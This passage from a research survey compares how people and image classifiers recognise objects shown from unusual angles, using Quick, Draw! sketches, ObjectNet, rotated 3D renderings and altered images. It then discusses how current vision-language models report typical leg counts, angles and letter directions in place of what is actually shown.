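| 120° | 6.4% | 957 ms | 19.8% |
| 150° | 12.7% | 963 ms | 21.4% |

For line drawings, the end-on view was the hardest, but not by much. People's error rate was 15.1% on end-on views, compared with 12.3% on side views, and they took less than a tenth of a second longer than they did at 60 degrees. Only the end-on view caused clear difficulty, and performance did not decline steadily as the object turned away from the side view.

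People failed to recognise more than half of the silhouettes seen end-on, even with unlimited time. Each silhouette had the same outline as the line drawing of that object, so the lines inside the outline must have made the drawings easier to recognise. The outline of a can-opener is usually enough from the side, but from the end it is a blob, and people need the details inside it.

A further experiment compared silhouettes with line drawings directly by having people read a word and then decide whether a picture matched it. When the object was shown end-on, people took 121 milliseconds longer with silhouettes than with line drawings, and their error rate was 15 percentage points higher. At the other angles, the differences averaged 44 milliseconds and 0.7 points. The end-on view therefore slowed people down even when they already had the name, which limits how far Liter and Bülthoff's result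 applies.

Lawson and Humphreys also tested a man known as HJA, who had trouble combining details into a whole after a stroke. He did no better with line drawings than with silhouettes. The lines inside the outline apparently help only if a person can relate them to the overall shape.

#### A different kind of failure

People and networks both do worse on some views, but for different reasons. People struggle when a view hides or squashes the parts that identify an object. Familiarity also matters, but it doesn't explain everything. In 1992, Edelman and Bülthoff showed people unfamiliar objects from many angles, each equally often, and people still recognised some views better than others, though the differences shrank in a second session.

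A side view of a pig clearly shows the snout, legs and tail, so people should recognise it easily. If the network often failed to recognise it, the most likely reason is that few players had drawn pigs from the side. Conversely, a network trained on thousands of sketches of can-openers seen end-on might recognise them better than people do.

### Sneakers, chairs and power outlets

Google found a similar problem with shoes. Jana and Lovejoy looked at more than 115,000 drawings of shoes and found that one style, resembling a sneaker, was overwhelmingly common. As a result, they write, the network "learned to recognize only this style" as a shoe.

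This is the company's account of its own network, so it is better evidence than one player's experience. But Jana and Lovejoy do not give the share of sneakers or the network's error rate on other shoes, so "only" may be an exaggeration. The example is also about the kind of shoe, not the angle it is drawn from. A person who would draw a sneaker when asked for a shoe still knows that a high heel is a shoe.

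The angle people draw from varies by country. When Jana and Lovejoy laid 1,000 drawings of chairs on top of one another, they found that people in some places drew them facing forward and people in others drew them sideways. Mug handles also pointed in different directions. Google's *A look at one billion drawings from around the world* mentions the same pattern for chairs. Since 41.3% of the drawings Pera and colleagues obtained came from the United States, a view normal in a small country could be rare in the training data.

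For one object, these differences seem to have affected recognition. *Fairness GAN* (2018) notes that the game recognised power outlets poorly for players in Great Britain but well for players in Canada and the United States. Britain and Canada had supplied similar numbers of outlet drawings, so a shortage of British drawings can't explain why the game did better for Canadians. The reason is probably that British sockets look different, while Canadians draw the same sockets as the much larger number of players in the United States.

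Jana and Lovejoy suggest giving rarer kinds of drawing more weight in training. In the pig and dog example, counting each side-view pig nine times would make side views half of all the pigs. If the two animals still counted equally overall, the probability that a side view was a pig would rise from 14% to 45%. "Dog" would remain the better guess without other clues, but mistakes on side-view pigs would be penalised much more heavily in training, which would push the network to learn the snout and the tail.

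To do this, Google would need to know which pigs are drawn from the side, and the public files do not record that. The fields that Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues list for each drawing include the word, the strokes, the time, the player's country and whether the network recognised the drawing, but not the angle.

### What researchers have measured

The evidence that sketch recognisers in general can recognise only the usual view of an object is mostly anecdotal. The pig is one drawing by one player, and Google published no figures for the shoes.

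The study by Pera and colleagues is a good reason to reject the strict version of the claim. Their data contained only drawings that the game's network had recognised, yet these fell into a median of two distinct groups per category, and watermelons formed nine. The recognised drawings included fish facing left and right, and both landline phones and smartphones. The network could evidently learn several forms of an object when enough people drew them.

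A weaker claim, that recognisers do worse on rare views, is much more plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *SketchyCOCO* (2020), which pairs sketches with photographs, comes closest to a count of viewpoints. Its developers sorted 50 examples from each category into eight ranges of angle, but they seem to have sorted the objects in the photographs, which came from an existing collection, so the count doesn't show how people choose to draw.

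It would be easy to estimate the share of pigs drawn from the side. If someone sorted 1,000 randomly chosen pig drawings by hand and found that 10% were side views, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

#### Tilted drawings

Cheng, Ren and Yang (2022), in *SSR-GNNs*, tested how well programs label drawings that have been tilted on the page. They trained the programs on two small sets of Quick, Draw! categories, one of seven shapes, such as squares and hexagons, and one of ten body parts, such as ears and hands. They then made 775 versions of each test drawing, turned by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted slightly. A drawing counted as a success only if the program labelled all 775 versions correctly.

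| Program | Shapes, original drawings | Shapes, all versions right | Body parts, original drawings | Body parts, all versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 87.1% | 21.9% | 80.1% | 31.1% |
| Graph transformer | 80.7% | 0.1% | 75.4% | 6.6% |
| Recurrent network | 75.4% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues' program | 73.0% | 73.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

The convolutional network works on the image, as Sketch-a-Net did. The next two programs work on the positions of points along the pen strokes. Cheng and colleagues' own program uses the distances between such points, which stay the same when someone turns or shifts the drawing. It was less accurate on the original drawings, partly because it had trouble separating the strokes in complicated ones.

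The fall from 87.1% to 21.9% partly reflects very strict scoring. A program with a 0.2% chance of error on each version would get all 775 right for only 21% of drawings if the errors were independent. Real errors on versions of the same drawing tend to occur together, so the average accuracy on tilted drawings could be high or fairly low. No people took the test, and a person might also make a mistake once in 775 attempts.

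The test shows that these programs had not fully learned that a tilted ear is still an ear. This may be because people usually draw things upright, so the training data included few tilted drawings. Developers often add tilted copies of the training drawings, but Yu and colleagues tilted the copies for Sketch-a-Net by no more than 5 degrees.

Tilting a drawing is a much simpler change than drawing the pig from a new viewpoint. Turning the paper rotates every line by the same angle, so a computer can produce as many tilted pigs as a developer wants. In a drawing from the side, the lines themselves are different, because the second eye disappears, the snout becomes a bump and the tail comes into view. Rotating a drawing of the pig's face cannot produce this side view. Cheng and colleagues' program would not help either, because the distances between points on the strokes would also change.

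#### The missing test

To test viewpoint properly, researchers need drawings of the same objects from several known angles, and few exist. *DifferSketching* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2022) compares sketch collections and lists Quick, Draw! and TU-Berlin as single-view. The multi-view collections contain at most a few thousand drawings and often cover only one or two kinds of object.

Xiao and colleagues collected sketches that could be used for such a test. They showed 108 people images of 136 computer models, most from two or three angles, and collected 3,620 sketches. Someone could train a classifier on Quick, Draw!, run it on these sketches and compare its accuracy with people's at each angle. The collection has only nine categories, and the participants copied an image instead of choosing an angle, but the test would still show whether the classifier loses more accuracy than people do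 as the angle changes. No one seems to have published this comparison. The better evidence on viewpoint comes from photographs and computer images of solid objects.

### How the game can narrow its own data

A player whose drawing the network fails to recognise loses the round, and that could make rare views even rarer in three ways.

The simplest is selection. Suppose again that 10 out of 100 players draw a pig from the side, and that the network recognises 90% of the front views but only 20% of the side views, or 81 front views and 2 side views. If Google trained the next network only on recognised drawings, side views would make up 2.4% of the pigs instead of 10%. With 60% of dogs still drawn from the side, the probability that a side view was a pig would fall from 14% to about 4%.

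Players may also adapt. The end screen shows them the kind of drawing the network expects, so someone who wants to win will draw a face next time. If half of the players who draw side views switched to faces, about 1% of the recognised pigs would be side views. A newcomer who drew a pig from the side would then do even worse than the Vice writer, although nobody would have decided that pigs should face forward.

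The network can also end a drawing early by guessing the word. In Pera and colleagues' data, the median drawing took 9.6 seconds, less than half the time allowed. According to *Deep Learning for Free-Hand Sketch* (Xu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2020), only some people who draw a cat include the body. A player who starts with a pig's head and intends to add the body may win as soon as the snout is in place. The stored drawing is then a portrait, which may be one reason portraits were so common.

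It is unclear how strong these effects were in practice. Google has not published how it chose drawings to retrain the game's network. The public files include drawings that the network failed to recognise, so Google kept at least some of them. Google says it moderated the public drawings individually, but Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues could find no description of how, and they warn that the moderation may have removed some unusual drawings. The variety that Pera and colleagues found shows that the game did not reduce every object to one form. But they had only drawings that the network had recognised, so they could not see which forms had dropped out.

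Each drawing in the full version of the public files has a date, so someone could check for such narrowing by sorting a sample of pigs from each month by angle and seeing whether side views became rarer. If they did, Google could counteract the selection by also training on the drawings the network failed to recognise. The game stores the word it gave the player, so even a pig that the network classified as a dog has the right label.

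## Everyday objects turned out of their usual pose, 2019 to 2026

An experimenter can use a 3D computer model of an object to make a picture from any angle and know the exact angle, which isn't possible with the drawings from Quick, Draw!. Researchers have used such models, along with commissioned photographs, to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose when a familiar object faces an unusual way. Some have also tested people on the same pictures.

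### Turning objects until the classifier fails

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and the rest were things found near roads, such as a traffic light. The team tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, on pictures of these models. It labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs, so their artificial look was not a serious obstacle.

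The researchers then randomly varied each object's position, distance and three-dimensional rotation. For the median object, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time. *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019) lists "bobsled", "punching bag" and "parachute" among the wrong labels for vehicles. Even turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the classifier had labelled correctly could produce an error.

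The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random distances made some objects small, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. The angle still clearly mattered, since the classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. No group of people took the test. Alcorn and colleagues judged many of the misclassified pictures recognisable but did not measure how many.

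ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This is only weak evidence that the two networks share a weakness if ResNet-50 was also right only 3% of the time, because it would then have misclassified about 97% of those poses even if their errors were unrelated.

Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same kinds. By contrast, a person who has learned what one school bus looks like upside down would have little trouble recognising another in that position.

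### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on photographs of real objects, which paid Mechanical Turk workers took at home. A phone app gave each worker an object to find, one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 ways to turn it, and one of three camera angles (from the side, from above or at 45 degrees). A box with labelled faces, laid over the camera image, showed the required pose, which workers could match to within about 20 degrees.

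The resulting dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, including chairs lying on their backs and teapots in bedrooms. Its licence forbids training on the photographs. For the 113 kinds that also had ImageNet labels, six well-known classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152, one of the six, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to say which objects were in a scene were right about 95% of the time.

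#### How much of the drop was due to pose

ObjectNet changed several things at once, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of pose alone. Barbu and colleagues reported that accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations. The gap was about 15 points for camera angles and about 15 for rooms. To calculate these gaps, they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object, then averaged the rankings.

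Such a ranking produces a gap even if the setting makes no difference. With about 40 photographs per room and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 points above the worst, and the best of three camera angles about 10 points above. Much of the reported effect of rooms and camera angles could therefore be noise.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show a cluttered room. A classifier that labels a photograph of a banana on a desk "keyboard" may have correctly recognised a keyboard that is also in the picture. Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only what was inside. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points over the published figures, and by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own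 results for whole photographs. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a paper on a later family of classifiers, also reports a solid improvement from cropping.

Clutter therefore explains a good part of the drop. Borji still found a large gap after cropping, probably much of it due to pose, along with unusual lighting and unusual examples of each object. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on its photographs. Training on 64 photographs of each kind of object raised accuracy on the 113 kinds from 29% to 50%. Singer and colleagues had more success with drawings, though they retrained several layers.

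#### Scores in 2026

Recent vision-language models do much better. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports that an improved version of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-style model, scored 91.3% on ObjectNet and 95.8% on ImageNet. The paper appears to use a more lenient measure than counting only the model's top guess, so the 91.3% is not comparable with ResNet-152's 29%.

The gap between the two collections is more informative. It is 4.5 points for this model, while the classifiers of 2012 to 2018 lost 40 to 45 points even with five guesses. The choice of categories may explain some of the difference, but most of the old gap has evidently gone.

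### What larger training sets add

Larger training sets probably account for part of that improvement. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on computer-generated images of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a shopping trolley. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower when the object was more than 10 degrees from upright than when it was nearly upright, and the drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

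The network that lost least was a version of EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which has about a million, did poorly as a group. But the number of images was not all that mattered:

- A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer.
- SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did worse than the best EfficientNet.
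- CLIP also did worse than its 400 million training images would suggest, perhaps because nobody had trained it further on ImageNet's labels.

The best EfficientNet had the advantage of training that included tilted copies of the images. It did very well when the researchers tilted the whole picture, but less well when they turned the object in depth. As with the pig, tilting a picture does not reveal a hidden side of the object. All the networks did worst on objects turned in depth by 90 degrees.

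Some of the remaining mistakes were reasonable. The best network confused a hammerhead shark with another kind of shark when its head was hidden, as a person would. But it also labelled a tank "shield" and a cannon "harp" or "guillotine". Abbas and Deny judged by eye that a person would probably have avoided these last errors.

Unusual conditions also compound. If a network is right on 90% of turned objects and 80% of unusually large or small ones, and the two problems are independent, it should be right on about 72% of objects that are both. This multiplication predicted most networks' results well, and even the best network fell to about 75%. A developer who relies on more data therefore needs examples of many combinations of angle and size.

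Accuracy fell much less with real objects. The CO3D collection contains videos that people filmed while walking round everyday objects. Accuracy on frames from these videos was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. People rarely film a bench from underneath, so the videos contain fewer extreme views than the computer images.

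### The angles people photograph from

Photographers' habits leave similar gaps in training data. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) compares the camera angles in several collections. In ImageNet3D, a set of about 86,000 photographs labelled with each object's orientation, the angles cluster sharply around eye level. The paper's own collection, 22.8 million frames from videos of 114,000 objects, covers all directions fairly evenly, with slightly more views from the front and from a little above.

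They trained the same kind of program on each collection to estimate an object's orientation. The table gives the percentage of estimates within 30 degrees of the right answer, allowing for objects such as bottles that look the same from several sides.

| Training data | Tested on ImageNet3D | Tested on Every9D-22M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet3D | 64.2% | 28.0% |
| Every9D-22M | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Both | 65.4% | 57.7% |

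A program trained on ImageNet3D can do well on similar photographs by assuming the camera was at eye level, much as a sketch recogniser can do well by assuming that a side view shows a dog. The assumption fails on the wider collection. The two collections also contain different objects, so the camera angle may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. But training on both brought accuracy on the wider collection back to 57.7% without lowering it on ImageNet3D.

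These programs estimated the orientation of objects but did not name them. The clustering matters for naming too, because a classifier trained on such photographs gets few examples of a chair seen from below.

### People and networks on the same pictures

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test. They made pictures of 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a violin, each at 180 random angles. The best EfficientNet from the earlier study labelled every picture.

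For each kind of object, the researchers kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and one rotated picture that it had mislabelled. It made no mistakes on six kinds, so the final set had 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones, 147 in all.

Each picture came with two possible labels, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly. If EfficientNet had misclassified the picture, the wrong label was the model's answer. Otherwise, it was usually the model's second-ranked label. For the three pictures of a bow tie, the wrong labels were "Windsor tie", "Band Aid" and "hammerhead shark".

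Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw each for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, to interrupt further processing of the picture, and then the two labels appeared. Each person saw 49 pictures, each of a different object. Afterwards everyone saw the same pictures again without a time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

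The researchers tested five vision-only networks and seven vision-language models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
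| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people recognised the rotated objects as well as the upright ones, while the vision-only networks lost about a third of their accuracy. The networks did well when the researchers turned the objects by only 10 degrees, which again rules out the artificial look of the pictures as the main problem.

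Gemini 1.5 Flash was the clear exception, with a score that differed from people's by about one picture. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because the wrong labels were ones another network had favoured, and partly because any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong.

#### Was the choice of pictures fair?

Choosing pictures that one network gets wrong can make other networks look worse than they are. Suppose a person and two similar networks each get 80% of pictures right. If an experimenter keeps only the pictures that the first network gets wrong, the second network will also get many of them wrong, because it tends to make the same mistakes, but the person's accuracy will hardly change. The person will then seem much better than the second network, although the two are equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

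To deal with this, Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet out of the comparison and looked separately at the 51 rotated pictures it had labelled correctly. On these, people were nearly 100% accurate, while the five vision-only networks averaged 80% and the best reached 82%. If anything, these pictures should favour networks, so the selection alone does not explain the gap.

The selection did enlarge the gap, however. The five networks averaged only 54.2% on the pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong. These made up nearly half of the rotated pictures, but the researchers put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at about 14.5%. If such pictures had made up only 14.5% of the rotated set, the five networks would have averaged about 76% instead of 67%.

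The check also leaves the wrong labels unchanged. Even on the easier pictures, the alternative was a label that a network had rated as plausible, such as "hair slide" for a canoe. Many of these labels are absurd to a person, so someone unsure about the picture could often find the answer by elimination. If people and models had to name each object without a list, people would probably score below 98.9%.

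### The same accuracy, different mistakes

People who saw the rotated pictures for 40 milliseconds were right on 69.8% of them, close to the networks' average of 67.1%, but they did not fail on the same pictures as the networks. This is evidence against the idea that a glance gives people about as much as a network computes in a single pass, and that everything people do better comes from further processing.

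The clearest evidence is that the pictures EfficientNet got wrong were also harder for the other networks, but apparently not for people. The networks' accuracy was 26 points lower on those pictures than on the ones EfficientNet got right. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, even at 40 milliseconds.

The researchers also calculated error consistency, which measures how far two observers fail on the same images. Pairs of networks scored significantly higher than pairs of a network and a group of people. The comparison is fair because accuracies were similar, but it used only 96 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. People's errors were also less predictable than the networks', as one would expect from people who barely saw the picture, so chance lapses may explain part of the low score between networks and people.

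A few pictures suggest what the difference might be. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, but most people got it right after 40 milliseconds. The networks labelled a jellyfish correctly, perhaps by using the fine pattern on its body, but most people chose the wrong label, perhaps because its outline and colour would also fit a lampshade.

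Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on overall structure when they glance briefly at an image, while networks rely on details. This fits the earlier experiments on texture and local shape, but the evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers interpreted after seeing the results. They acknowledge that a proper test would have to change the objects' surfaces and structure separately.

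### What people may do with more time

People's accuracy on rotated objects rose by 19 points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, and by another 10 with unlimited time. The researchers list several possible reasons. The eye and brain deliver different kinds of information at different speeds, so a longer look may provide more evidence. Later stages of the visual system also send signals back to earlier ones, mostly after about the first 80 milliseconds, and the flickering noise may interrupt these signals after a very short exposure. With still more time, people can move their eyes between parts of an object and draw on other areas of the brain.

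People may also turn the object in their minds. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same block shape from different angles or two mirror-image shapes. The time people needed grew in proportion to the angle between the shapes, as if they were turning one to match the other at about 60 degrees a second.

At that speed, a person would need 1.5 seconds to mentally turn an object by 90 degrees, which fits within the 2 seconds people took when they had no time limit. But the two short exposures differ by only 110 milliseconds, in which a person could turn the object by less than 7 degrees. Steady mental rotation therefore cannot explain the larger of the two gains.

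People may not always rotate objects steadily in their minds. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, let people turn one of two block shapes with a thumbstick in virtual reality. The shape vanished while it turned, so they could not watch for the moment when it matched. They usually made a single turn, averaging 73 degrees, and decided once the shapes were within about 45 degrees of each other. Some answered quickly without turning anything, even when the angle between the shapes was large. The researchers conclude that people can jump to a new angle in their minds and compare rough descriptions of the shapes.

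Matching two block shapes differs from naming one object, however, because the second shape shows people which angle to turn the first one to. Someone looking at an upside-down corkscrew has to work out which end is the top, and may need to recognise the corkscrew first. In that case, people might use mental rotation to check a guess rather than to produce it.

Ollikka and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because it did not track people's eyes or vary the angle systematically. The effect of unlimited time is also not quite certain, because people had already seen the pictures once and the two labels were on the screen from the start, so someone who read "stretcher or matchstick" first could look for wheels. The gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds does not have this problem, since only the viewing time differed.

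The vision-only networks do not improve with more viewing time. A chat model is given both labels in its instructions and can use them to reinterpret the picture, which may have helped Gemini. But GPT-4o and the Claude models were also given both labels and did worse. Google may have trained Gemini on more images of rotated objects, or on pictures of these 3D models, which were available online.

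### Networks trained on several views of a scene

A network can also learn about shape from images of one scene taken from several positions, as people learn by moving around. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network trained this way. During training, it received several images of the same scene and had to predict where each camera was and how far away each part of the scene was, and estimate how reliable each prediction was.

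In the test, two pictures showed the same object from different angles and a third showed a different object. People had to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract shapes with no name. The researchers gave VGGT the pictures in pairs and treated its confidence as a sign of how well they matched. The picture with the least confident matches counted as its answer. They did not train VGGT for this task.

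VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, but the difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which was trained on single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the improvement came from what its later stages learned from multiple views.

VGGT also tended to have lower confidence on the comparisons that people found hard. People were right 63.0% of the time on the comparisons where VGGT was least confident, and 92.5% where it was most confident. This is a closer resemblance than Ollikka and colleagues found, but the correlation is between averages over large groups of trials, which hide disagreements about individual pictures.

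VGGT does not name objects, so it could match two views of a corkscrew without recognising it as a corkscrew. But matching views is the part of the task that caused the older classifiers so much trouble. Bonnen and colleagues' result suggests that those classifiers failed partly because they had learned from unrelated photographs, in which nothing indicates that two very different pictures show the same object.

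### Whether the gap remains

The strongest models of 2026 can probably name a common, clearly visible object in an unusual pose as well as people can. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score was already within about one picture of people's in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% on a set of 24 visual tasks, including folding and three-dimensional views. On a version with less familiar material, they scored 80.6% and 73.0%. These results are only indirect evidence because the tasks do not involve naming rotated objects.

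A direct test would need new 3D models that have never been online, and free-form answers from the AI systems. It would also need many more pictures, because people and Gemini both scored so close to 100% on the rotated objects that a set of 96 is no longer large enough to measure a difference between them.

The gap probably remains for smaller classifiers trained mainly on ordinary photographs, which contain as few chairs seen from below as they did in 2019. Recognising a turned object also does not require judging how far it has turned, and *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that many current models do this far less well than people.

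## Current models that report the usual count, angle or direction

Vision-language models now name most objects correctly, even in unusual poses, but they can still get a detail wrong by reporting what is typical. For example, a model may count four legs in a picture of a dog with five.

### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for such errors by altering familiar images. They used an image generator to make side views of 91 well-known animals and add a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also changed logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. People discarded any picture that was poor or debatable. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

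The five models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones they did very badly:

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one too many | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns of a game board | 2.3% |
| Parts of a logo | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on a flag | 9.3% |
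| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.9% |

The overall average was 17.05%, but this includes the illusions, where guessing gives 50% and half the pictures were unaltered. The other six tasks averaged 11.4%.

When the models miscounted an animal's legs, they gave the normal number 94% of the time. They were right on 78% of the original illusions, but on only 24% of those that the researchers had changed to make the well-known answer false. In one classic illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because of the circles around them. A model that has learned "they are equal" from descriptions of the illusion will be wrong when the two circles differ in size.

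The usual answer can come from the rest of the image rather than from training. In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks followed a simple rule in every cell but one. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned them in training, yet 56% of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Correct answers replaced about half of the usual answers that disappeared, and other mistakes replaced the rest. The background evidently encouraged the usual answer, but the models also had some trouble counting.

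Image generators can have the same bias. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew four.

### Later models

*Seed2.0*, a results page from ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the company behind TikTok, gives newer models' scores on the same test and on CountBench, a test of ordinary counting.

| Model | Vo and colleagues' test | CountBench |
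|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 90.3% |

The models' scores differ by at most 7 points on ordinary counting but by 56 points on the altered images, so differences in counting ability can't explain much of the gap on the altered images. General strength doesn't explain it either, because Seed2.0 Pro has the highest score here even though ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) says the series still trails the leading international models in some respects. The card lists better visual reasoning with fewer hallucinations among its aims, so targeted training may have helped. So might training on similar pictures, since Vo and colleagues had put theirs online.

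*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026, revised in October) reports a larger and more controlled test. It used 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Fourteen open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each chose from four answers.

The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%). A correct answer on a normal picture doesn't show whether a model counted, because it could also get that answer by recalling that rabbits have two ears.

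The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors. If the models had simply miscounted, their errors should have been spread fairly evenly over the three wrong options. Models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%).

These scores are for models with reasoning switched off, so the same models may score higher in a chat product. In four open models, switching reasoning on raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points.

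### Ninety degrees

*Rotated, but How Far?*, a study from October 2026, found a similar tendency with angles. The researchers used photographs of 73 products on a turntable. They showed a model two views of the same product and asked it to choose which of nine angles between 0 and 180 degrees the product had turned through. Each angle was correct equally often. The researchers then asked the same questions without the photographs.

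| Model | Answers of 0°, 90° or 180° | The same, without photographs | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.8% | 97.5% | 24.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.4% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.6% | 100% | 22.2% |

The photographs mainly helped the models recognise when the object had not turned, in which case the models always answered 0 degrees. But 67% to 75% of all their answers were 90 degrees, and those answers were right only 12.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

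People chose the exact angle only 56.5% of the time, but their wrong answers were typically close, such as 45 degrees for an object that had turned by 30. If they always missed by one option, each wrong answer was off by 15 or 30 degrees, and the average error across all questions was 7 to 13 degrees.

A program that answers 0 degrees when the two views are identical and 90 degrees otherwise would be right on two of the nine angles, or 22.2%, the same score as two of the models. Its average error would be 40 degrees. Another observer could also be right 22.2% of the time but miss by only one option on the rest, with an average error between 12 and 23 degrees. Only the errors show that this observer measured the angle roughly, while the program just detected that the object had moved.

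Rounding to the nearest familiar angle would also produce many answers of 0, 90 and 180. An observer who rounded would answer 0 for a turn of 30 degrees and 180 for a turn of 150, so the errors would still depend on the true angle. The three models' answers did not follow this pattern.

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.4, chose the exact angle 34.6% of the time. When it only had to say whether the turn was small, medium or large, it was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people. The researchers report that the commercial models' answers were similarly concentrated on the three familiar angles.

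### Letters on an eye chart

Opticians use a chart on which the letter E points left, right, up or down to test the eyesight of people who can't read. In July 2026, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu gave such charts to the chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini (*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, 2026). Each chart had 61 letters. On four charts all the letters pointed the same way, and on two the directions were mixed.

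| Model | Accuracy, fast mode | Accuracy, thinking mode | Most common wrong answer, fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | Right (53% of errors) |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | Down (80%) |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | Right (73%) |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | Right (59%) |

When Grok and Gemini made errors, they usually read the letter as pointing right, like a familiar, ordinary E. In fast mode, Gemini read the chart of upward letters entirely wrong. Familiarity does not explain Claude's errors, which came mostly from reading upward letters as pointing down. Claude may have confused the two opposite directions, or applied the words "up" and "down" to the wrong part of the letter.

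The chart design exaggerates the pattern. When all 61 letters point the same way, a model tends to give one answer for the whole chart, so one mistake produces 61 identical errors. Claude's 80% amounts to about 650 letters, or fewer than a dozen misread charts. The study's 50,420 judgements therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent judgements would.

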